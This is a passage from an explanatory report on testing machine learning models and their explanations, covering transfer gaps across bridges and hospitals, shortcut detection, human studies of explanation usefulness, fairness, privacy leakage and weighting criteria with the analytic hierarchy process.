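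The team chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing the weight on asthma. They also knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For instance, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, which would have made pregnancy look protective.

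Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, and the researchers could inspect its curves. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. They could delete the asthma term or have an expert redraw it, but either change would rest on medical judgement, because the hospitals had treated too few asthmatic patients at home to measure their risk there.

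### Measuring the transfer gap

The transfer gap is a model's error in the new setting minus its error in the old one:

G = E(new) − E(old)

Randomly splitting one data set into training and test sets can't show whether a model will work somewhere new, because both sets come from the same places. Suppose an engineer has 400 vibration recordings from each of five bridges, half made before a repair and half after. She trains a network to tell damaged bridges from sound ones and plans to use it on a sixth bridge. With a random split, the network misclassifies 4% of the test recordings.

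The network may have learned to recognise each bridge. Suppose bridge A vibrates 3.0 times a second when sound and 2.9 when damaged, while bridge B vibrates 2.5 times a second when sound and 2.4 when damaged. The network can apply a separate threshold to each, but it has no threshold for a new bridge that vibrates 2.7 times a second, which could be sound or damaged.

To find out, she trains five networks and leaves a different bridge out each time:

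| Bridge left out | Error on unseen recordings from the other four | Error on the bridge left out | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 9% | 5 points |
| B | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| C | 4% | 41% | 37 points |
| D | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| E | 4% | 13% | 9 points |
| Average | 4% | 17% | 13 points |

The average gap of 13 points is a poor summary, since the network does acceptably on four bridges and little better than guessing on bridge C. She should report the worst case and find out what is unusual about that bridge. Although she has 2,000 recordings, she has only five tests of transfer. Even if the five were a random sample of similar bridges, one failure in five would be consistent with a failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, and only testing more bridges would narrow that range.

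A network can also have a small gap because it performs badly everywhere. One that guesses is wrong half the time in both places and has a gap of zero, so the report should include both error rates. It should also give separate figures for false alarms and missed damage, because their consequences are very different.

What to leave out depends on where the model will go:

- For a new site or structure, leave out all the data from whole sites or structures.
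- For use next year, train on earlier data and test on later data.
- For extreme weather, leave out the hottest or coldest weeks.
- For a new operating state, leave out a whole range of speeds or loads.

The turbine-blade experiment left out whole test runs but used only one rig. Leaving out whole bridges can similarly miss a problem that all the bridges share. If the engineer made all the recordings before repairs in winter and all those after repairs in summer, a network could detect cold weather instead of damage and still pass the test on every left-out bridge. She would need winter recordings of undamaged bridges to notice this. She also needs to choose the network's settings without looking at the left-out bridge, or her results won't show how well the network works on a new one.

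An ordinary split can hide a large drop in accuracy on new data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a network to find breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals whose images had different tints. They deliberately took 98% of the healthy tissue from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network was 99.0% accurate on 200 validation images with the same mix, but only 55.3% accurate on 6,800 images with every combination of hospital and diagnosis equally common, a transfer gap of almost 44 points.

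The validation set did contain a clue, because the network's only two errors were on the only two images of one rare combination of diagnosis and hospital, such as cancer at the hospital with mostly healthy patients. Reporting accuracy separately for each combination would have shown 0% for that group, although two images are too few to prove much.

### Why a model trained on one bridge fails on another

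*Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (Zhang and Liang, 2025) reviews 68 studies that tried to move vibration-based damage detectors between structures or conditions. Bridges that look alike can differ in stiffness, materials and supports, which all affect how they vibrate. Temperature and traffic also change the vibrations of an undamaged bridge, and sensors may be in different places or stop working. Engineers seldom have examples of damage on the new bridge to retrain with, because most structures are healthy for most of their lives.

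The review cites a theoretical limit on the error in the new setting, which in simplified form is:

E(new) ≤ E(old) + D + C

D is the difference between the two settings' input data, and C is large when no single rule would work well in both. The transfer gap is at most D + C. Collecting more data from the old bridge does not reduce either term.

Domain adaptation methods are designed to reduce D, usually with unlabelled data from the new setting, but they can't be relied on to reduce C. C was the problem with the pneumonia model. The same kinds of patient would have kept arriving, so D could have been close to zero, but their outcomes would have changed with their treatment. A hospital that monitored only the incoming patient data would have seen nothing unusual.

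Zhang and Liang describe three main families of remedy, besides building in physical knowledge:

- **Statistical alignment** transforms the data so that both bridges have similar distributions. A simple version matches the average and spread of their healthy recordings. In the invented example, this would amount to measuring each bridge's drop from its own normal frequency. It requires healthy recordings from the new bridge, and many older structures have none from their original condition.
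- **Adversarial alignment** trains two networks against each other. One extracts features from the vibrations, and the other tries to tell which bridge they came from. The first learns features that defeat the second but still identify damage on the bridge with labels. If the training pushes too hard to make the bridges indistinguishable, it can erase subtle signs of damage.
- **Generative methods** create artificial examples of damage, for instance by turning recordings of a sound structure into what it might produce if damaged.

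Souza and colleagues transferred a damage detector between prestressed concrete bridges at temperatures from 10 to 36 °C. Its accuracy at distinguishing damaged and undamaged states rose from below 30% to above 90% after statistical alignment. But always choosing the more common state would give at least 50% accuracy, so the improvement over this simple baseline is smaller than the improvement over the unaligned detector. The method also uses its own guesses about the new bridge as provisional labels, so early mistakes can spread.

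Other results in the review are more modest or come from easier tests. Alignment improved anomaly detection on French railway tracks by 14%. A laboratory study found that detectors trained on several bridge spans were more robust than those trained on one. Song and colleagues transferred a detector from a 32-metre span to a 24-metre span, but both spans were simulated. Zhang and Liang warn that the studies can't be compared fairly because their data, measures and test procedures differ.

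The researchers report nearly all successes, but they call negative transfer, where knowledge from one structure makes a model worse on another, one of the most critical obstacles. Data from two structures can be statistically similar even though the structures behave differently. The researchers therefore propose checking whether the structures are physically similar, for example in stiffness and vibration patterns, before attempting a transfer. There is no agreed measure of physical similarity yet.

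Adaptation also makes alarms harder to explain, because they depend partly on data from other structures. The review recommends inputs with a physical meaning, such as natural frequencies, and maps that show which sensors or parts of a signal the model used. Even a map that highlights the frequencies an engineer expects has to pass the tests of faithfulness.

For certification, Zhang and Liang suggest verifying the original model with controlled laboratory data and the adaptation step with a small amount of field data or realistic simulations. The system should raise no alarms on healthy structures and detect known damage with bounded uncertainty. This division is sensible, but adaptation can change what the original model receives or how it responds, so certifiers also have to test the two together. Field data from healthy bridges can reveal false alarms but not missed damage, which is the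 more dangerous error.

### What physical knowledge adds, and where it misleads

Engineers can build physical knowledge into a network by limiting it to meaningful inputs or by giving part of it the form of a known equation. They can also add a penalty during training:

Total loss = prediction error + λ × violation of the physical equations

The number λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. For a simple structure with stiffness k and mass m, the natural frequency is f = (1/2π)√(k/m). A network with this constraint can't link a loss of stiffness to a higher frequency, even if a chance pattern in the training data suggests it. The constraint also holds on a new bridge, so it can help with transfer. Zhang and Liang describe a study that used physical knowledge to choose what to learn from. A system for assessing earthquake damage gave more weight to buildings with similar stiffness and vibration,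 and became more accurate and stable.

However, the equation can't identify the cause of a change in frequency. A 10% loss of stiffness lowers the frequency by about 5%, whether a crack or warm weather caused the loss, and so does an 11% increase in mass. A network can therefore satisfy the equation perfectly and still mistake one cause for another. If the equation is wrong for the new structure, perhaps because it doesn't account for a joint that slips, the penalty pushes the network towards the wrong answer.

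*Deep Bayesian Filtering for Nonlinear Structural System Identification* (Liu, Vlachas and Chatzi, 2026) compares a purely data-driven model with two that include physical knowledge. The benchmark was a three-dimensional frame in an earthquake, with only a few acceleration sensors. Including physical knowledge made the models' internal states easier to interpret but did not guarantee accurate forecasts.

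They also found that reconstruction, a common way of testing such models, is too lenient because the model estimates the frame's motion using measurements from the period in question. When the model had to forecast the motion without those measurements, its errors were about three to five times as large, so a model that reconstructs motion to within 2 millimetres might forecast it only to within 6 to 10 millimetres. A model may therefore seem to fit a new structure because the sensors keep correcting it. To test whether it has learned how the structure behaves, an engineer should withhold the measurements. Liu and colleagues list validation on real structures as future work.

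### Whether explanations reveal the failure in advance

A spurious feature, or shortcut, such as the tint of the cancer images, predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If an explanation shows that a model depends on one, engineers could learn that the model won't transfer before they have any data from the new setting.

Researchers have recently tested explanations by planting a shortcut and checking whether the explanation reveals it, with some success. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise dogs, ships and cars, with the same small patch added to some of the training images. As the patch became more common, a growing share of the most important pixels fell inside it. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), attributions to real concepts shrank as networks relied more on a planted shortcut. The size of those attributions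 correlated strongly with accuracy on images without the shortcut (0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another), but the experiment used only four levels of the shortcut.

In *Learn to Rank* (2026), researchers retrained an image classifier with a white circle in every training picture of sunglasses. They then explained the retrained classifier with a method that had learned from the original one. The first heat map highlighted ordinary features of the picture and missed the circle, so an engineer who looked only at that map would have seen no sign of a problem. The heat map moved towards the circle only after the researchers updated the explanation method on the retrained classifier.

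In all three experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested three types of explanation on two medical tasks and a dog breed identification task. People who already suspected a visible shortcut could use the explanations to confirm that a model used it. When the shortcut was unknown, none of the methods detected it conclusively.

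One difficulty is that people usually inspect explanations one image at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance, and testing statistically whether the rankings differ between models across a whole data set. But *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that pooling importance scores across images assumes the shortcut is in about the same place in every image. This assumption is reasonable for a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, but less so for a stain or a surgical instrument.

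Delzer and Bender tried to find unknown shortcuts by sorting heat maps into clusters, expecting images on which the network used a shortcut to form their own cluster. On four of the nine data sets they tested, they could not get usable clusters even after extensive tuning. The method worked consistently only when the shortcut was as simple as a bright background. In the cancer images, it once missed the tint and instead grouped images by a black bar across some of them. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it may have been a second, unplanned shortcut.

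Counterfactual explanations did better. When the software had to turn an unsmiling face into one that the network would classify as smiling, it sometimes strengthened a watermark and left the mouth alone, which shows that the network was using the watermark as a shortcut. A person can label such images correctly and add them to the training data. Of the five correction methods that Delzer and Bender compared, this one had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine data sets. On a naturally biased set of ovarian follicle images, it raised accuracy from 72.5% to 83.9%.

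The method may work less well in practice. Bender helped develop it, and the experiments replaced the human expert with a network trained on unbiased data, which a team with a real shortcut problem wouldn't have. The method also failed on one version of the cancer data, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Explanations seem most useful for suggesting what to test. The asthma rule was a warning only because doctors knew how hospitals treated those patients and that the model might change that treatment. No heat map or list of rules contains that information. Doctors might have missed a less surprising rule, such as the one about chest pain.

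A small test can be enough to confirm a suspected shortcut. The engineer collects cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as cancer images from the hospital that supplied mostly healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender's network classified only 9.2% of its worst group correctly, so it would get about 18 of 20 images from that group wrong. For pneumonia, the equivalent cases would be asthmatic patients whom doctors had sent home. Sending patients home to create test cases would be unethical, so a hospital has to rely on medical knowledge and any records of patients who went without intensive care.

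## How to test usefulness to people, fairness and privacy

The asthma rule helped doctors, but an explanation can be faithful and stable and still not help the person who receives it, so testers also have to observe what people do with it. Four properties matter here, and each should improve a different kind of behaviour:

| Property | Meaning | What people should do better |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | The explanation tells a person something that helps with the task | Make more correct decisions than with the model's output alone |
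| Comprehensibility | Its audience can follow it easily | Answer questions about its meaning in the time they would have at work |
| Actionability | It tells a person what to change to get a different outcome | Choose a change that they can make and that works |
| Translucence | It is open about its own limits | Look for other evidence when the explanation is unreliable |

To test translucence, a tester needs explanations known to be wrong, for example because they failed a deletion test. If people rely on these as much as on the accurate ones, the warnings aren't working.

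### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do:

- **Application-grounded:** real users do the real task, such as radiologists diagnosing patients with and without explanations. This gives the most direct evidence but costs the most. Explanations written by human experts are a useful comparison.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without specialist knowledge, do a simplified task. This suits general questions, such as which format people can follow under time pressure.
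- **Functionally-grounded:** nobody takes part, and researchers calculate a substitute measure, such as the number of rules in a list. This makes most sense once experiments with people have validated the measure.

Few researchers go beyond the third level. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 128 (0.7%) with a human study. Their keyword search could have missed studies described in other words, which may partly explain why the figure is so far below Moshkovitz and colleagues' 11%.

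### Simulation tests

In a forward simulation test, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. They might read a loan application with its attributions and say whether the model would approve it. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

In a counterfactual simulation test, the person sees the input, the output and the explanation. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person is then asked what has to change to produce a different output. Other researchers change the input and ask the person to predict the new output. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even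 though the answer about dolphins was correct.

People can often guess a model's output without any explanation, so testers need a baseline. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a two-phase test of whether people predict better after seeing explanations than before.

Some researchers save money by using language models in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can make predictions without using the explanation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five simulators. The explanations helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. A team that had tried only a weak simulator would have thought the training had worked.

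Good results in tests with people may not carry over to real decisions either. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals with output from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In a simulation test, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either kind, and most preferred the explanations that showed similar meals.

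In a separate experiment, participants had to judge for themselves whether a meal was high in fat. The 65 who saw explanations mostly preferred those that listed ingredients to those that showed similar meals. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar meals. The simulation test had not shown this difference.

The researchers think this happens because a simulation test forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. A simulation test also doesn't measure whether the model is right, so a person could predict every output of a bad model and still not know which ones to reject.

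### Trust as calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance means accepting a model's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. It is a better goal than more trust, which is an improvement only when the model is trustworthy. Testers can measure calibrated reliance by recording separately how often people accept correct outputs and how often they reject wrong ones.

Suppose an engineer must decide whether each of 100 pumps needs repair, and a model gives correct advice for 80 of them. The choice is yes or no, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision.

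| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice | 68 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Rejects correct advice | 12 of 80 | 6 of 80 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 74% | 89% |
| Team accuracy | 82% | 79% |

The explanations make the engineer agree with the model more often, but the team becomes less accurate. The engineer accepts more good advice, which adds six correct decisions, but also accepts more bad advice, which loses nine. The team goes from slightly more accurate than the model alone to slightly less accurate.

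If p is the model's accuracy, a the share of correct advice that people accept, and r the share of wrong advice that they reject, then:

Team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here the explanations raise a from 85% to 92.5% and lower r from 70% to 25%. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same changes would raise the team's accuracy from 83.5% to about 86%, even though the engineer would be much worse at catching errors. Team accuracy alone therefore can't show whether an explanation improved anyone's judgement.

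### What recent experiments found

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. They randomly varied whether people saw a written explanation and whether people saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications.

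Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The separate verdicts had a similar effect on correct advice but significantly lowered rejection of wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. People were more willing to follow the advice when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had ensured that agreement was unrelated to accuracy. Overall accuracy ranged from 61.8% with neither addition to 66.9% with both, so every group would have done better by always following the AI. Participants received a fixed fee, which gave them little reason to study the explanations.

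Specialists may use explanations better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The other groups each saw one kind of GPT-4 output, which was either a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

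The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI (p = 0.001) and by 7.2 points over the diagnosis alone (p = 0.040). The group given the list scored 2.5 points above the group without AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.446). When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the AI's first choice 80.0% of the time with the list, 30.6% with a diagnosis alone and 30.4% with the reasoning.

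Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helps doctors spot its errors. Doctors who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone. GPT-4 was right more often when it gave its reasoning (80% of cases, against 75% for the diagnosis alone), which probably accounts for some of the gain. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but there was no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

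Experiments with images also give mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, though 20 of them became less accurate. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, but adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant improvement.

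If an organisation keeps a person in the process to catch errors, the most relevant measure is how often that person rejects wrong outputs. These experiments give little evidence that explanations raise that rate. Requiring people to make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's recommendation may help more. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided most accurately under this requirement.

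### When developers write the explanations

Researchers designed the explanations in these experiments, but in most companies developers do this work. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 194 graduate students to explain a device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The students had taken classes on explanation methods, and most had work, internship or research experience in data science. They spent about eight hours on the task, and each wrote one explanation of the whole system and another of a single result.

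In the first experiment, 124 participants received a policy on explanations. The researchers varied its length and stated purpose, but neither made much difference. In the second, the other 70 received the long version, and their grades depended on following it. Compliance rose on most requirements, though only 20% reported which personal data the device used.

Enforcement barely improved the explanations. The researchers judged that 88% of them would make no sense to people without machine learning expertise. Nearly all participants in the first experiment highlighted parts of the eye image, often without describing what the highlighting meant. One printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Only four explanations of a single result met the policy's US eighth-grade reading level (about age 13).

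The better explanations for patients used plain words to state the result, what it meant and what to do next. Clinicians the researchers consulted wanted even less detail and no annotated image. No patients or nurses tested the explanations, so the 88% is an expert judgement rather than a measured failure. Even so, checking an explanation against a list of required contents is a poor substitute for testing it with its readers.

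### What explanations can show about fairness

An explanation can reveal that a model uses a protected characteristic such as sex, or an input that stands in for one. It can also help find the source of a known disparity. But it can't establish that a model is fair, because fairness depends on how outcomes and errors differ across groups.

Researchers have several definitions of fairness, and they can conflict. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. Equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates among people who qualify. Equalised odds adds that unqualified people must also have equal approval rates. Suppose a lender receives applications from 100 women and 100 men:

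| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 70 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 40 (80%) | 56 (80%) |
| Approved among those who would not | 5 (10%) | 3 (10%) |
| Approved in total | 45% | 59% |

The lender satisfies equalised odds exactly, but women's approval rate is 76% of men's, below the 80% that American anti-discrimination guidelines use as a warning level. Someone has to decide which definition of fairness matters for this use. An attribution for a single applicant doesn't contain any of these rates, so the lender has to calculate them across applicants.

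Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people correct a biased model. They asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers had deliberately biased the model, which predicted timely repayment for 40% of women and 60% of men. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others instead saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

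Attributions helped people notice the bias when gender was visible, but not when the model used the university. In both cases, people who saw attributions accepted fewer women than people who didn't. Unfaithful attributions did not cause this drop, because the attributions came directly from the weights of a simple model. Accuracy also rose, because the researchers had built the bias into the repayment data, so the explanations would have passed a test that measured only accuracy.

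Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model was biased, and told some of them which universities were linked to women. When participants also saw attributions, these disclosures led them to make fairer decisions if the bias came through the university. Without attributions, even full disclosure made people more aware of that bias but did not significantly change their decisions. Group measurements and explanations therefore seem to work better together than separately.

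In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole, both alone and with AI recommendations displayed next to a measure of ethnic bias. They showed less sex and ethnic bias with the recommendations and bias measure than when they decided alone. Adding the bias measure to the recommendations made only a marginal further difference, so some of the improvement probably came from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced across groups. The bias figures came from a random number generator, so the study can't show that people would respond correctly to real ones.

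### How explanations expose private data

Measuring fairness usually requires records of sex or ethnicity, which are themselves sensitive. Explanations create a further risk because they contain more information than a prediction does. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and sorted them by aim:

- **Membership inference** finds out whether someone's record was in the training data. According to *DeepLeak* (2026), a model is often so confident about a case that small changes to the input don't affect its output, which makes the attributions small and uniform. Models tend to be more confident about cases they trained on, so such attributions can give a training record away.
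- **Model inversion** reconstructs private inputs. Suppose a credit model subtracts 4 points for each missed payment. Anyone who knows this and sees a stranger's report with an attribution of −12 can work out that the stranger missed three payments.
- **Model extraction** copies the model. In one study, attackers copied an image classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 queries that returned gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel. They needed 1,000 queries when the system returned only labels.

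To test for these risks, a team attacks its own system once with the explanations and once without, keeping the attacker's knowledge and number of queries the same. The difference in the attacks' success shows how much the explanations leak. Oksuz and colleagues found that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. Turning explanations off may not be enough, since an attacker can sometimes derive them from the predictions, and limiting queries doesn't protect a customer whose report someone steals.

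Privacy can also conflict with faithfulness. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites evidence that better attributions can leak more about who was in the training data. A common defence, differential privacy, adds random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the result. The team should therefore repeat its accuracy and faithfulness tests after adding the noise.

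### How explanations help people game a system

People who know how a model works can change their behaviour to get a better result. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this effect in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A phone app paid participants if it classified them, based on their phone use, as members of a certain group, such as high earners. When participants learned how the app classified them, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. It fell by only about 8% for a model that the researchers had designed to rely less on behaviour that is easy to change, such as sending text messages.

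*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) defines gaming as behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. An applicant who pays off debts after reading an explanation may have become a safer borrower, which would not be gaming. Disclosing inputs that people can't change also carries little risk of gaming, so organisations can usually disclose a good deal.

Some inputs are hard to handle because people can change them without becoming more likely to repay, such as the credit limits in Lipton's example. An explanation that mentions these inputs is actionable for the applicant but harms the lender. To find such inputs, a lender can give explanations to a random half of refused applicants and follow everyone who later gets a loan. If those who saw explanations raise their scores but repay less often than the new scores predict, the explanations are helping people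 game the model.

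## How to set minimum standards and weights

Tests can show that two properties conflict, as privacy and faithfulness sometimes do, but someone still has to decide which matters more. The procedure below uses minimum standards, which a system must meet regardless of its other scores, and weights, which set how much each remaining property counts relative to the others.

It comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing between options when aims conflict. Suppose a company wants a network to detect faults in its pumps:

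1. **State the decision and the harms.** The company is choosing a detector that tells engineers which pumps to inspect. A missed fault can destroy a pump, while a false alarm wastes a visit.
2. **Name the properties and their tests.** Each property needs a measure and suitable data. The list should also state whether the property belongs to the model or to its explanations.
3. **Set minimum standards.** The company removes every option that fails one.
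4. **Weight what remains.** The weights add up to 1.
5. **Score the options.** For each property, the minimum standard scores 0 and the best realistic result scores 100. The company multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.
6. **Vary the weights.** If a small change produces a different winner, the options are too close for the weights to settle the matter.
7. **Record the reasons.** The record includes the options that failed and any disagreements.

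*An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (British Government Analysis Function, 2024) separates the people who supply evidence about performance from those who state preferences. An engineer may do both, but their preference for one detector should not affect its test results. The guide also leaves cost out of the weighted score and compares it with the total benefit at the end.

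### Why minimum standards come first

In a weighted sum, a good score on one property can make up for a bad score on another. This is reasonable for price and comfort in a car, but it can lead a company to choose explanations that are easy to understand and false. In this invented example, each score runs from 0 to 1:

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Stability | Total, equal weights | Total, faithfulness counts double |
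|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent written reasons | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Attributions | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, the written reasons rank first even though they barely describe the model. Doubling the weight on faithfulness fixes this case, but written reasons with a faithfulness of 0.5 would then score 0.73 and rank first again. A larger weight only raises the amount of clarity needed to make up for each error.

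A weighted sum also assumes that the value of improving one property doesn't depend on the level of another. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to watch for people who answer "it depends" when asked to compare two properties, because this suggests the assumption is false. For example, the value of stability depends on faithfulness, since making a false explanation more stable helps nobody. Once every option is reasonably faithful, the assumption becomes much more plausible.

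A weighted sum can also hide an unmet legal requirement. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten explanation methods against the law's explanation duties. They first excluded methods that produce the wrong kind of explanation. For Article 86, which covers explanations to people affected by certain high-risk systems, a method had to be able to explain an individual decision after it was made. They then gave mandatory properties a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5.

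SHAP ranked first for Article 86, with a score of 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which explains a prediction with a short if-then rule, ranked second with 0.68. The researchers class stability as mandatory under this article, but they rated Anchors 1 out of 5 for it, the lowest possible rating. Its top rating for brevity offset this. If they had required at least 3 out of 5 on every mandatory property, only SHAP and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build rules, would have remained.

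Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the researchers' rankings. This is somewhat reassuring, but they moved all the legal weights in the same direction and kept faithfulness, robustness and complexity equally important. The ratings are also their own judgements, since they revised every score in a first draft by ChatGPT. They gave SHAP full marks for including every input that matters and no others, which is hard to reconcile with the correlations below 0.3 between SHAP values and measured effects in a language model.

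### How high to set a standard

The law sometimes sets the minimum. Otherwise, the company can work backwards from the harm it will accept. If its pumps develop 50 faults a year, each missed fault costs £40,000, and it will accept losses of at most £100,000 a year, the detector can miss an average of 2.5 faults a year, so it must catch at least 95% of them.

The standard should also specify how much evidence is enough. A detector that catches 19 of 20 test faults scores 95%, but its true rate could easily be lower. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59, assuming that the test faults are independent and typical of the faults that will occur in use.

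For transferability, the standard should apply to the worst-performing site, since an average can hide a failure like the one on bridge C. For faithfulness, a sensible starting standard is a clear improvement over a random explanation on more than one measure.

One objection to minimum standards is that a tiny difference can decide whether an option passes. If the minimum is 95%, a detector that catches 94.9% of faults fails, even if it is excellent in every other way, while one that catches 95.1% passes. The Government Analysis Function advises against narrowing the acceptable range unnecessarily. When an option falls just short, the company should test it further and check whether the threshold reflects a real limit, but it shouldn't lower the threshold merely because a favourite option failed.

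If every option fails a minimum standard, the company can restrict the detector to pumps whose failure does little damage, keep its existing inspections, or look for a better model. Choosing the option with the highest total anyway would defeat the purpose of the standards.

### Comparing properties in pairs

People find it hard to produce a set of weights directly. *On the Measurement of Intangibles* (Saaty, 2013) describes the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare two properties at a time and judge how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9.

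Suppose the company judges that reliability counts twice as much as transferability and four times as much as causality, and that transferability counts twice as much as causality. Each row of this table compares one property with all three:

| | Reliability | Transferability | Causality | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.57 |
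| Transferability | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Causality | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

To get the weights, the analyst multiplies the three numbers in each row, takes the cube root of each product, and divides each cube root by their sum, which is 3.5 here. For three properties, this gives exactly the same weights as Saaty's method, which uses the table's principal eigenvector.

These judgements are perfectly consistent, because two times two is four. Suppose the company changes the last one so that transferability and causality count equally. The cube roots become 2.00, 0.79 and 0.63, and the weights become 0.58, 0.23 and 0.18. The judgements are now inconsistent, because reliability can't count twice as much as one property and four times as much as another if those two count equally.

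Saaty's consistency ratio measures how badly the judgements conflict:

CR = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / RI

n is the number of properties, and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals n when the judgements are perfectly consistent. RI is the average value of the bracketed part for randomly filled tables, which is 0.58 for three properties. In the changed example, λ is 3.054, so the bracketed part is 0.027 and the ratio is about 0.05. If the company had instead judged causality twice as important as transferability, the ratio would have been 0.19.

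The usual rule is to accept a ratio of up to 0.1 and otherwise repeat the comparisons. In *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, Obata and Shiraishi (2026) point out that Saaty's original threshold of 0.1 had no theoretical basis. They also question whether the same value indicates the same degree of inconsistency for three properties as for ten.

Twelve properties form 66 pairs to compare, so people may want to skip some. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) finds that the pattern of skipped pairs affects how many random sets of answers pass the 10% rule. Saaty recommends comparing no more than about seven items in one group.

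A low ratio doesn't show that the weights are right, and changes that pass the test can still affect the decision. Suppose two detectors score 70 for reliability. The first scores 80 for transferability and 10 for causality, and the second scores 40 and 80. With the original weights, the first scores higher overall, by 64.3 to 62.9. With the changed weights, the second scores higher, by 64.9 to 61.3, although the ratio of 0.05 is well within the limit.

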